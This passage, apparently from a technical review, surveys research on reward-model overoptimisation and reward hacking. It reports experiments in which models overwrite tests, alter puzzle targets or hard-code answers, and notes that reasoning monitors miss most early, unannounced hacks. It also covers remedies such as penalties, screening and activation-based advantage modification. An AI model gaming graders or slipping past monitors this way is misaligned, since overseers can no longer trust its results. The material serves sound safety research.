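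The same formula suggests what happens if developers retrain the proxy during a run. Suppose they do this k times at equal distances, each proxy is as good as the last, and the distances add up. Each stage then contributes (d/k)(a − b·ln(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k)

For the same total distance, using k proxies in turn raises the gain by b·d·ln k, so going from one proxy to two adds as much as going from two to four. Gao and colleagues derived this but did not test it. According to Wang and colleagues, a later study by Wolf and others found that repeated retraining slowed overoptimisation, with smaller gains in later rounds.

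### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for how the coefficients change with the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues supply one. They combine their two limits on the gain, one from the KL budget and one from the data, and prove that the best achievable gain grows as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, leaving out constant factors.

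The logarithm arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, which limits the gain in the same way as best-of-n sampling with n = 2M. To show that a gain of this order is achievable, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair within a set of about √(2M) answers, which uses up the M comparisons and produces a complete ranking. With 300,000 comparisons, the upper limit corresponds to the best of 600,000 answers and the construction to the best of about 775, but the gains differ only by a factor of about 1.4.

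The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.3. It labelled pairs of answers that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had written to 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site. The researchers trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers and used each proxy to choose the best of n. They then recorded the highest average gold score over all values of n.

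With error-free labels, a curve of the form a + b√(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in that peak score. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. When noise changed about a third of the labels, the a + b√(ln M) curve explained around 95% or 96%.

These results are good evidence that extra data has sharply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest proxy, plain ln M fits about as well with clean labels (99.0%) and slightly better with noisy ones. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, ln M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, and over such a short range its square root is nearly linear in ln M. Each fit also uses just ten proxies and includes a free constant that isn't part of the theorem. However, for the two larger proxies with clean labels, the square root predicted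 significantly better than plain ln M.

The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow with ln M, since a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Multiplying the data by 500, as in this experiment, then adds only 6.2 nats. In best-of-n sampling, that raises the safe number of answers about 500-fold too, because KL grows with ln n. Reinforcement learning would benefit much less. If its safe budget also rose from 6.4 to 12.6 nats, and d grew in proportion to steps, 500 times as much data would allow only about 40% more steps.

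That last figure is a rough extrapolation from two separate studies. Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies. They used best-of-n sampling and a method that approximates ideal reinforcement learning by giving more weight to high-scoring answers within the same pool of 8,192. Real reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same improvement, so ln M shouldn't be read as a literal limit in nats for a training run. The experiments also fit the height of the peak but not the KL at which it occurs, so the rule for the budget still depends mainly on the theorem.

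### Training without a separate reward model

Developers can also train a policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting policy. DPO has no separate grader to exploit, and the policy doesn't generate new answers during training.

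In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that quality still rises and then falls. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to train Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The training data was about 92,000 human comparisons. They varied how strongly training held the policy close to its starting point, and measured quality by asking GPT-4 whether it preferred the model's summary to one written by a person.

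When that constraint was weak, quality peaked after the policy had seen about 25% of the data, or roughly 180 of 720 updates at 128 comparisons per update. The researchers evaluated only a few checkpoints per run, so the peak could be somewhat earlier or later. Still, the decline started well before the policy had finished one pass through the data, so repeated exposure to the same examples cannot have caused it.

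Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the comparisons leave too much about the policy undetermined. Suppose the data contains one comparison in which answer A beats B and another in which B beats A, while answer C never appears. The training objective depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B. Any policy that gives A and B equal probability satisfies it perfectly, even one that puts nearly all its probability on C, however bad C is. In a small simulated environment, all three methods did move substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

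Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these results surprisingly well, with GPT-4's preferences replacing the gold score. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL, the general form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The results therefore support a curve that rises and then falls as √KL increases, but they aren't enough to choose between the two formulas.

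The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to overoptimisation. This is compatible with Gao's finding that policy size hardly matters, because in DPO the policy also serves as its own reward model, so making it larger improves both.

### Newer models and judges

More recent experiments replicate the rise and fall, though the timing varies a lot. *APLOT* (2025) trained several proxies based on Llama 3.1 8B and used a 27-billion-parameter gold model. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score for several standard proxies levelled off or fell once KL passed about 2 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 19 answers. The paper proposes a competing training method, whose gold score kept rising, so the researchers had a reason to choose a test on which standard proxies do badly.

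*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied proxy judges that write their verdicts as text. "Answer-only" judges gave just the verdict, while "thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on readers' votes for short stories on Reddit. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and learned from the gold model's labels. The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion. At each step, the policy wrote two new stories for each of 192 prompts, and a DPO update favoured the story in each pair that the judge preferred. The gold model then compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted the results to Elo ratings.

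The main runs lasted about 460 steps. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, the gold rating peaked at very different times.

| Policy size | Judge | Approximate peak step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Thinking | Near the end |
| 4B | Thinking | 320 |
| 8B | Thinking | 130 |
| 4B | Answer-only | 420 |
| 8B | Answer-only | 450 |

Changing how a judge of the same size worked moved the 8B policy's peak from step 130 to step 450. The policies with answer-only judges peaked so late that the runs barely include a decline, and their true peaks may lie beyond step 460.

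In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, larger policies peaked earlier with thinking judges, contrary to what Gao and colleagues found. The two studies use different training algorithms and different kinds of proxy. They also compare policies differently, Gao and colleagues by KL and Raychev and colleagues by training steps. This could explain the disagreement if larger policies reached the same KL in fewer steps, but in Gao's runs they took more. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but say that their data doesn't identify the mechanism. Their error estimates don't cover variation between repeated training runs, so the order of the peaks may be partly due to chance.

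The clearest result is that a judge's accuracy doesn't predict how well it will hold up during training. At every size, thinking judges agreed with the gold model more often than answer-only judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories. But policies trained with answer-only judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons, and the average advantage across all eight was 126 Elo points. Ratings also fell further after the peak for policies trained with thinking judges, by an average of 130 points compared with 60.

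Within the training of a single thinking judge, using the less accurate version as the reward also produced better stories. That version, taken after 250 steps, agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time, compared with 82.3% after 300 steps. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, but Raychev's results don't support extending that to judges of different kinds. Rafailov and colleagues also found no relationship within a given model size between accuracy on preference pairs and the quality of the resulting summaries. A developer therefore can't estimate how long a proxy will remain useful just by testing it before training.

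Raychev and colleagues also varied how strongly training held the policy near its starting point. Over about 260 steps, the gold rating peaked at 1,122 under the weakest constraint and below 400 under the strongest. That fits Gao's account of the KL penalty as a kind of early stopping. A strong constraint slows both the improvement and the later decline, and these runs seem to have ended before the decline became important.

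### Where gold models differ from people

None of these experiments asked people to rate the optimised answers. Gao and colleagues point out that this omits another source of overoptimisation, the difference between what raters reward and what they want. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

The gold and proxy models often come from the same family. Gao's were all versions of GPT-3 and Raychev's of Qwen3. If both models overrate the same kind of answer, the gold score can keep rising after a human reader would have noticed a decline. The experiment would then place the peak in quality too late and underestimate how quickly optimisation does harm.

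Raychev's stories give some reason to worry about this. In one of the matched comparisons that the answer-only judge won, 94% of the stories written at the peak of the gold rating began with the same line. The gold model compared stories in pairs, which doesn't penalise a policy for writing the same opening every time. The model agreed with readers' votes 79% of the time, but the researchers measured this on human-written stories, not on the output of a heavily optimised policy.

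They also had a different, much larger Qwen3 model compare stories from the two kinds of judge in two of the settings. It chose the answer-only judge's story in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. The advantage of answer-only judges may therefore partly reflect the preferences of the gold model, which was itself an answer-only judge.

The policies in Gao's study were also too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that can, so the decline could be much more abrupt in a stronger model than the smooth one in these experiments.

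## Experiments with planted loopholes: how many training steps reward hacking takes

Experiments with gold models track a gradual loss of quality, averaged over many answers. Loophole use is easier to count because each answer either exploits the loophole or doesn't. Researchers choose a task whose true result they can check, put a known flaw in the grader, and train a model on the flawed score without telling it about the flaw. They record the share of answers that exploit the flaw at each training step, which shows when reward hacking begins.

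*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a number game. In one puzzle, the model had to combine 6, 10, 83 and 96 to make 57. It received one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and returned edited versions of both. The reward depended on whether the returned test passed, so a model could earn it by solving the puzzle, rewriting the test so that it always passed, or changing the puzzle. One model wrote 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 and changed the target from 57 to 175. The researchers also checked every answer against the original puzzle, but did not use the result in the reward.

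Other planted flaws reward something irrelevant to the task. Prime Intellect, a company that hosts reinforcement learning runs, describes a secret bonus for using a particular word in a short text in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL. One language model scores each answer from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria, and a second adds 0.5 if the answer has an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The tasks come from HealthBench, a set of medical questions, and VerInstruct, a set of instructions with checkable requirements. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, instead let models overwrite the tests for LeetCode puzzles, much as Wong did.

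| Study | Model | Loophole | Threshold | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | HealthBench, friendly closing (tone) | Score gap and common feature | 68 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | HealthBench, set phrase (lexical) | Same | 91 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | HealthBench, self-praise | Same | 460 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | HealthBench, fixed layout (format) | Same | None |
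| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | VerInstruct, lexical | Same | 116 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | VerInstruct, format | Same | 301 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | VerInstruct, self-praise | Same | 478 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | VerInstruct, tone | Same | None |
| Prime Intellect | Llama 3.2 1B | "Forgotten", in 7.81% of texts at the start | Half of rollouts | 11 |
| Prime Intellect | Llama 3.2 1B | "Midnight", 1.56% | Half of rollouts | 18 |
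| Prime Intellect | Llama 3.2 1B | "Ocean", 0.47% | Half of rollouts | 44 |
| Prime Intellect | Llama 3.2 1B | "Copper", 0.31% | Half of rollouts | 45 |
| Prime Intellect | Llama 3.2 1B | "Tuesday", 0.16% | Half of rollouts | Over 100 |
| Wu and Tang | Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.2 3B | Overwriting the tests | Judged from the curves | About 25 |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, both fine-tuned first | Editing the puzzle or its test | Judged from the curves | Under 100 |

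The steps in different studies aren't equivalent. Prime Intellect used 128 rollouts per step, while Wu and Tang used 256. The learning rates also differ by a factor of more than 30, from 0.000003 in Countdown-Code to 0.0001 at Prime Intellect.

The measured onset of reward hacking can depend as much on the detection threshold as on the loophole. CHERRL's rule requires both the average bonus per answer and the share of the highest-scoring answers that contain the rewarded feature to reach a threshold. Wang and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 for the bonus and 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% for the share, and reported the most frequent onset across the twelve combinations. For the set phrase on HealthBench, every combination put the onset between steps 91 and 95. For the layout on VerInstruct, the onset ranged from step 301 to step 443, because the layout spread too slowly for the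 run to have a sharp onset.

### Which flaws a model exploits first

Wang and colleagues distinguish a flaw's *discoverability*, meaning how early the onset comes, from its *exploitability*, meaning how fast the exploit spreads afterwards. They suggest that discoverability depends on how the rewarded feature relates to real success early in training, and measure this with an odds ratio:

OR = (odds of the feature in successful answers) / (odds of the feature in unsuccessful answers)

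Suppose 10% of successful answers and 17% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise. The odds are 0.11 and 0.20, so the odds ratio is 0.54. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers, so training on the honest part of the score discourages it while the bonus encourages it. If the ratio is above 1, both encourage it.

Over the first 60 steps, the ratio was 0.53 and 0.57 in the two self-praise runs, which had the latest onsets. It was 0.86 for the layout on VerInstruct, 0.91 and 1.09 for the set phrases, and 1.02 for the friendly closing. The rank correlation between ratio and onset is strong (−0.83), but it comes from the six runs that had an onset, with one run for each combination of task and feature.

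The test with different bonus sizes weakens it. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

| Bonus | Set phrase, HealthBench: onset | OR | Layout, VerInstruct: onset | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 133 | 0.79 | 316 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 0.91 | 301 | 0.86 |
| 1.0 | 70 | 0.87 | 262 | 0.95 |

The set phrase always had the earlier onset, so its odds ratio should always be higher, but it is higher only with a bonus of 0.5. If the ratio is calculated from the first 30 steps instead, it is lower at every bonus size. These figures don't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the relationship holds throughout. The ratio may explain why self-praise took so long, but it doesn't reliably predict the order of the other features. It also doesn't account for how common a feature is, so two features can have the same ratio even if one appears in half of all answers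 and the other in one in a thousand.

A larger bonus sped up exploitation of the set phrase. The phrase reached 20% prevalence at step 139 with the smallest bonus and step 80 with the largest, so more than tripling the bonus cut the number of steps by only about 40%. A modest effect is likely with GRPO because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. If the bonus were the only difference between the answers' rewards, its size would cancel out.

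The size of the bonus made almost no difference to how quickly the layout spread. The layout's prevalence reached 30% at step 311 or 312 in all three runs. The apparent shift in onset from step 316 to step 262 may arise because onset is defined as the step at which the average bonus per answer reaches a fixed threshold. That average is the size of the bonus times the share of answers that earn it, so a larger bonus reaches the threshold at a lower share.

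The layout also illustrates what Wang and colleagues mean by exploitability. It spread much more slowly than the features in the other five runs, whose prevalence rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. To find out why, Wang and colleagues asked the untrained Qwen3-4B directly for each feature. The model produced the set phrase in 100% of 300 attempts, the friendly closing in 99% and self-praise in 95%, but the layout in only 66%. It seems reasonable that a model needs longer to exploit a pattern it often gets wrong, though only one run supports this.

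The model could write a friendly closing almost every time on request, so difficulty can't explain why VerInstruct's friendly closing never became common. Wang and colleagues think friendly closings are so rare in answers to those instructions that training had little to reinforce. They suspect that the model would have found the bonus in a much longer run.

Reward hacking began latest with the bonus for self-praise, yet that bonus led to the lowest final scores on both HealthBench and the instruction-following test. Training without any bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the self-praise bonus, the score fell to 36.1, and with the bonus for friendly closings it ended at 43.2.

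Wang and colleagues also tested whether someone without access to the hidden scores could tell from the training logs when reward hacking began. Their automated detector, an AI agent that compares answers from early and late in training, was off by an average of 20 steps. A simpler monitor, which checked three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. Both used logs of finished runs, so the agent's accuracy doesn't show that it could have detected hacking in time to stop a run.

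### How much the starting frequency predicts

Prime Intellect's experiment with single words is the most direct test of whether rare exploits take longer. The model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word. "Copper" was initially 25 times rarer than "forgotten", and its onset came about four times as late. For the same difference in frequency, the simple growth model for rare exploits predicts an onset 2.3 times as late with a natural gradient and 5.7 times as late with normalised rewards and very large groups.

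The estimates for the rarest words are imprecise. The listed frequencies match 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50 stories out of 640. If the sample was 640 stories, "Tuesday" appeared in one of them, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%. The words also differ in how easily they fit the story. Rewarding "copper" changed little else, because a forest story can easily include a copper key. Rewarding "Tuesday" also made "iron" 20 percentage points more common and "seven" 12 points more common, as if the model had switched to a different kind of story.

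Prime Intellect's data cover words that appear in as few as roughly one in 600 stories. That range is too narrow to support its conclusion that no exploit is rare enough to be safe and that anything with a non-zero probability will eventually be amplified. A real exploit might start at a rate of one in a million, and a run can end before the model samples it at all.

The results from SimHack seem to contradict Prime Intellect's. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs under 33 recipes, each a combination of starting model, problem order and training settings. One starting model initially hacked more often than another but took substantially longer to reach onset, again defined as hacking in half of the rollouts.

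But Prime Intellect compared different exploits on the same model and task, while Deng and colleagues compared different starting models and recipes. Starting frequency can predict which exploit spreads first in one set-up without predicting which of two set-ups fails first. Deng and colleagues accept that starting frequency is informative but deny that it is enough.

Prime Intellect's other experiments support this. In them, the word "silver" was rewarded in texts that also had to satisfy rules about length, punctuation and vocabulary. The topic and the hidden word stayed the same, and only how the rules were scored changed.

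| How the rules counted | Honest score | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|
| All rules had to hold | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule | At its maximum from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule was enough | At its maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Reward hacking began earliest when the honest score couldn't improve, either because the rules were too hard or because the model already satisfied them. If every text in a group gets the same honest score, only the hidden word can make their rewards differ, so the whole update favors using it. A rule against the letter "v", added to block the hidden word "silver", made the hacking worse because the honest score became so hard to raise that the model took the bonus instead.

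Telling the 1-billion-parameter model not to write about metals unexpectedly made hacking start earlier, at step 41 instead of step 64, possibly because mentioning metals made related words more likely. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the start moved from step 66 to step 53. Khalifa and colleagues explicitly told a 7-billion-parameter model not to touch the test, using a stricter and a milder wording. This kept hacking below 20%, but the share of puzzles the model solved honestly fell to zero with the stricter wording and settled near 40% with the milder one.

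### Failed attempts, retreat and rebound

In Wu and Tang's experiment, the models tried to rewrite the tests from the first step. Most attempts failed because the models wrote real checks into their replacement tests that their own solutions couldn't pass. Training therefore made rewriting less common over about the first ten steps. From roughly step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the puzzles, with little success. They then went back to rewriting the tests, but replaced the checks with print statements that always succeed, and this version soon became the most common. The pattern appeared in both models with five different random seeds.

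A high starting frequency of hacking attempts can mislead. Attempts were common at the start, but few earned any reward. Counting them would have suggested a very early onset, and watching only the first 15 steps would have suggested that the model had stopped trying to hack. The onset was still early compared with the 80 to 100 steps in Wong's experiment. That experiment used the same reward values and number of rollouts, but its model hardly ever tried to replace the tests at first.

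Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase taught the models what kind of output passes, which led to the better hack. They didn't test this. Random variation could also have produced a few rewrites without checks, which training then reinforced.

Wu and Tang tested why the models went back to hacking. Given easier puzzles, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, while Llama 3.2 3B, which solved fewer, did return to it. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, lowering the limit from 50 to 10 of the 256 rollouts. The honest phase got shorter as the limit fell. This is good evidence that honest success delays hacking, since the loophole and the puzzles stayed the same as the limit changed.

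This result is compatible with Prime Intellect's finding that hacking starts earlier on very easy tasks, because the rewards work differently. In Wu and Tang's set-up, a correct solution already earns the full reward, so rewriting the test adds nothing. Prime Intellect adds a bonus for "silver" to the task reward, so even a perfect text scores higher with the word in it. Making a task easier should therefore protect against exploits that replace the work, but not against those that earn extra reward on top of it.

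Wu and Tang's remedy, *Advantage Modification*, uses the model's internal activations. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences that differ mainly in whether the speaker intends to take a shortcut, such as closing support tickets without fixing the problem. From 60 of these pairs they computed the average difference in activations, which gives a direction associated with shortcuts. None of the sentences involved programming, yet the direction separated hacked rollouts from others very well. During training, they measured how far each rollout points in that direction and expressed it as z, the number of standard deviations above the group's average. In the more effective version, they multiplied the reward of every rollout with a positive z by

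1 − α·σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A hacked rollout with a reward of 3.5 and z = 1 has a σ(z) of 0.73. With α = 1 it keeps 0.94 points, still more than the 0.5 for an honest solution that compiles but fails. With α = 2 its reward drops to −1.6. Since σ(z) is above 0.5 for every positive z, α = 2 makes the reward negative for any rollout with an above-average score, including honest solutions. This probably explains why Phi-4-mini's hacking rate fell so sharply, from 84.0% with α = 1 to 24.9% with α = 2.

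| Model | Hacking, no remedy | Hacking, with remedy | Puzzles solved, no remedy | Puzzles solved, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 24.9% | 1.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.9% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 18.1% | 11.5% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 16.0% | 14.0% | 24.5% |

Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% of the puzzles when it trained without the loophole, so the remedy recovered most of the lost ability. A penalty based on the verdict of another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, came fairly close, with hacking rates of 31.6% for Phi-4-mini and 23.6% for Llama. These rates all come from the end of 200-step runs, so they don't show whether the remedy stopped hacking from spreading or only slowed it.

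### Predicting the onset before training

If the start of reward hacking depends on how often the model finds the exploit, how often honest answers earn reward, and luck, a developer could simulate all three before paying for a full run. SimHack is based on this idea. Its simulator stores the starting probabilities of the three outcomes on each problem and two adjustments, one for correct answers and one for hacks, and never runs the language model during a simulated run. Each simulated step works as follows.

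1. For each problem in the batch, multiply the starting probabilities of a correct answer and a hack by e^Δ, where Δ is the relevant adjustment, and rescale so that all three probabilities add up to 1.
2. Draw 16 or more rollouts from these probabilities and score them as GRPO does.
3. Combine the scores of the correct and hacked rollouts, using learned weights for how strongly each problem and behaviour influences the others. This gives two numbers, A and b, for each adjustment on every problem, including problems outside the batch.
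4. Calculate the change A·Δ + b, average it with recent changes, multiply it by the learning rate and add it to Δ.

The term b can start a behaviour on a problem where training hasn't yet changed anything, while A strengthens or weakens a change already under way. Suppose a problem starts with 1% hacks, 20% correct answers and 79% other failures, and training on other problems raises its hacking adjustment by 0.1 at every step. If the adjustment for correct answers stays at zero, the share of hacks rises to 2.7% after 10 steps, 36% after 40 and 60% after 50. The share grows slowly at first and then quickly, as in the simple growth model.

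The simulator also ranked the eight test recipes well, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual onset, compared with 0.67 for estimates from five real runs of each recipe. The ten small reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three training runs of the 4-billion-parameter model, and can be reused for any number of candidate recipes.

The learning rate also affected the onset of hacking. The recipe with zero prediction error used a learning rate of 0.00003 instead of 0.00007, and hacking probably never became dominant. A lower learning rate also slows honest learning, so an onset after more steps isn't necessarily an improvement.

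Changing the order of the problems is more promising. Deng and colleagues simulated different orderings, picked four of their own designs that looked safe, and trained real models on them. They compared these with four simple orderings: random, easiest first, most hackable first and most hackable last. Hacks reached half of the rollouts 96.6% later on average with the chosen designs than with the simple orderings. Accuracy before that point was also 4.7% higher in relative terms, which suggests that the delay didn't come from slower learning.

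One of the four orderings used for comparison was easiest first, in which hacking starts early, so a developer who already uses a better ordering would gain less. The simulator also needs reference runs in which the same loophole produces detectable hacks. A developer with such runs already knows about the loophole and could often repair it instead, though Deng and colleagues argue that repairs may not keep up as training environments become more complex.

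The learned weights also show which problems spread hacking to others. In a second set-up, the loophole let a solution pass by satisfying only the examples printed in the problem. At the start, wrong solutions that passed by luck were quite common, and solutions that deliberately hard-coded the examples were much rarer. Hard-coding still took over. It works on any problem with printed examples, whereas a lucky bug usually helps on only one. The most influential hack was a solution to a grid-colouring problem that returned memorised answers for three grid sizes and zero for everything else.

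### What the model has learned before

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that has already trained on worked examples, and those can contain hacks. Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on the number game without any worked examples. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the game, even though they could also edit the test.

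Khalifa and colleagues then collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes rewrote the test when it couldn't find an answer. They kept every solution that passed its own test, a common way of filtering such data, and about 1.2% of the 15,599 they kept were cheats. After fine-tuning on this set, the models still hardly ever cheated, but within 100 steps of reinforcement learning some had started to exploit the test. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which hadn't cheated before, reached hacking rates of 80% to 90% during training.

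Hacking stayed near zero in Llama 3.1 8B and below 20% in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from the examples and repeated the run with Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly. At least for that model, the hacking depended on the cheating examples, of which there were fewer than 200.

To measure the effect of the share of cheats in the training data, they fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. All three models began hacking latest with 5%. Llama 3.2 3B eventually reached a hacking rate of about 80% with every share, so the share changed only how fast it got there. In Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the share also affected the final rate, which was about 19% and 40% respectively with 5% cheats, and 45% to 52% with 10% or 20%.

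The proportion of cheats in the training set seems to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B hacked more when cheats made up 5% of the set than when they made up 1.2% of a larger set, where it hardly hacked, although the 5% set had only 100 different cheats, about half as many as the larger one. Honest examples may also protect a model. Qwen2.5-3B cheated on about 60% of puzzles when it had no examples, more than it did after fine-tuning on a set with 5% cheats.

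The examples also determined which exploit the models used. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B almost always overwrote the test, as o4-mini had. Without examples, Qwen2.5-3B always changed the target number instead. A model can therefore be quick to start using an exploit it has seen and still not use other exploits of the same grader.

Models can develop a tendency to reward hack without seeing examples of it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model on documents that discussed reward hacking but didn't demonstrate it. The model's behaviour still changed, mostly in the first 64 training steps.

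A model that has learned to hack in one setting can also start hacking sooner in another. Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a monitoring model classified as hacks rose from 4% before this training to 41% after it. The fine-tuned models had overwritten the test in the number game, but on HumanEval they hard-coded the expected answers.

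### Runs in which hacking hardly appeared

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found that its models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all. It used about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit, and each problem contained a hint from which a model could in principle work out the flaw. In a typical run with Qwen 3 models of 8 or 14 billion parameters, the gap between the flawed grader's scores and the secure grader's grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Part of that small gap came from honest attempts with bugs that weak tests missed.

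Qwen3-4B learned to exploit Wong's loophole within 100 steps, so the model family alone can't be the reason. The variety of exploits may explain it. In Wong's setup, fake tests worked on every puzzle. When there are 26 kinds of exploit, success on one problem helps with another only if the model learns a general tendency to look for flaws.

Qwen models don't seem to learn easily to use exploits without being asked. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 13 of 26 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

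EleutherAI then switched to GPT-OSS because it wanted a model that would hack. Wong chose puzzles hard enough to produce hacking, and Wu and Tang deliberately gave their models write access to the tests. These choices make sense for studying hacking, but they mean that the onsets in the table come mostly from set-ups where researchers expected hacking to appear quickly. The onsets are therefore a poor guide to how long a model would take to start exploiting an unknown flaw in an ordinary training environment.

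The models are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the evidence on how size affects hacking is mixed. Among models given the same fine-tuning, Khalifa and colleagues saw the most hacking in those with 7 and 8 billion parameters, though one model of that size did not hack at all. Prime Intellect's 3-billion-parameter model hacked slightly later than its 1-billion-parameter one. A more capable model finds more exploits, but it also solves more problems without them, which delays hacking when a correct solution already earns the full reward.

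In a follow-up, EleutherAI studied the early phase in more detail, using supervised fine-tuning on exploits instead of reinforcement learning. GPT-OSS 20B's rate of hacking on unfamiliar kinds of exploit rose from 0.03% at the first checkpoint to 1.1% at checkpoint 25, 35% at checkpoint 76 and 61% at checkpoint 228. Four kinds of exploit, mostly the more complicated ones, didn't appear before checkpoint 25.

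EleutherAI also searched the model's written reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the successful hacks had no such word in the reasoning before them, compared with 16.7% at checkpoint 44. Many of the early hacks looked like ordinary attempts that triggered the flaw by accident. A monitor that searches the reasoning for signs of intent would have missed most of these early hacks.

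## Experiments that try to delay or prevent reward hacking

A remedy for reward hacking can delay it, lower its final rate, or change only what the model carries over from training into later use. A short experiment can't always show whether a remedy prevents hacking or only delays it.

*Steering RL Training* compares penalties, screening and inoculation prompting in Wong's LeetCode set-up. The model, puzzles and loophole stay the same, so the remedies can be compared directly. Each version had three runs of 200 steps. In the baseline runs, which had no protection, the model always began to hack by about step 100 and ended at a hacking rate of 79%.

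### Penalties and screening

Penalties and screening both need a monitor, which examines each rollout and flags suspected hacks. A *penalty* subtracts 3.0 points from a flagged rollout's reward before GRPO calculates the advantages. Passing the tests earns 3.0 points, so a flagged hack keeps only the 0.5 points for formatting. *Screening* removes flagged rollouts from the update, so training neither reinforces nor discourages them.

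With a monitor that used the true labels, hacking ended at about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening. Wong also tried less reliable monitors: the true labels with 10% or 30% flipped at random, a *probe* (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations), and Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge. Across all these monitors, with equal numbers of screening and penalty runs, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or 40% to 60%, so an average over three runs can be misleading.

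Screening is weaker because it never makes hacking less likely. It only removes the effect of the hacks that the monitor catches, while those it misses still get their full positive advantage. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks, training reinforces hacking about a tenth as strongly while hacks are rare. In the simple growth model, this delays the onset about tenfold but doesn't prevent it. Screening also shrinks the batch. In one of Wong's runs, the monitor screened out more than half of the rollouts, and the hacks it missed came to dominate the updates.

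A penalty can reverse the push if it is large enough. Suppose the monitor flags a share c of hacks and a share f of honest attempts, and the model solves the puzzle honestly with probability s. With a penalty of P, a hack earns 3.5 − cP on average and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − fP. Hacking therefore earns less than an honest attempt only if

P > 3(1 − s)/(c − f)

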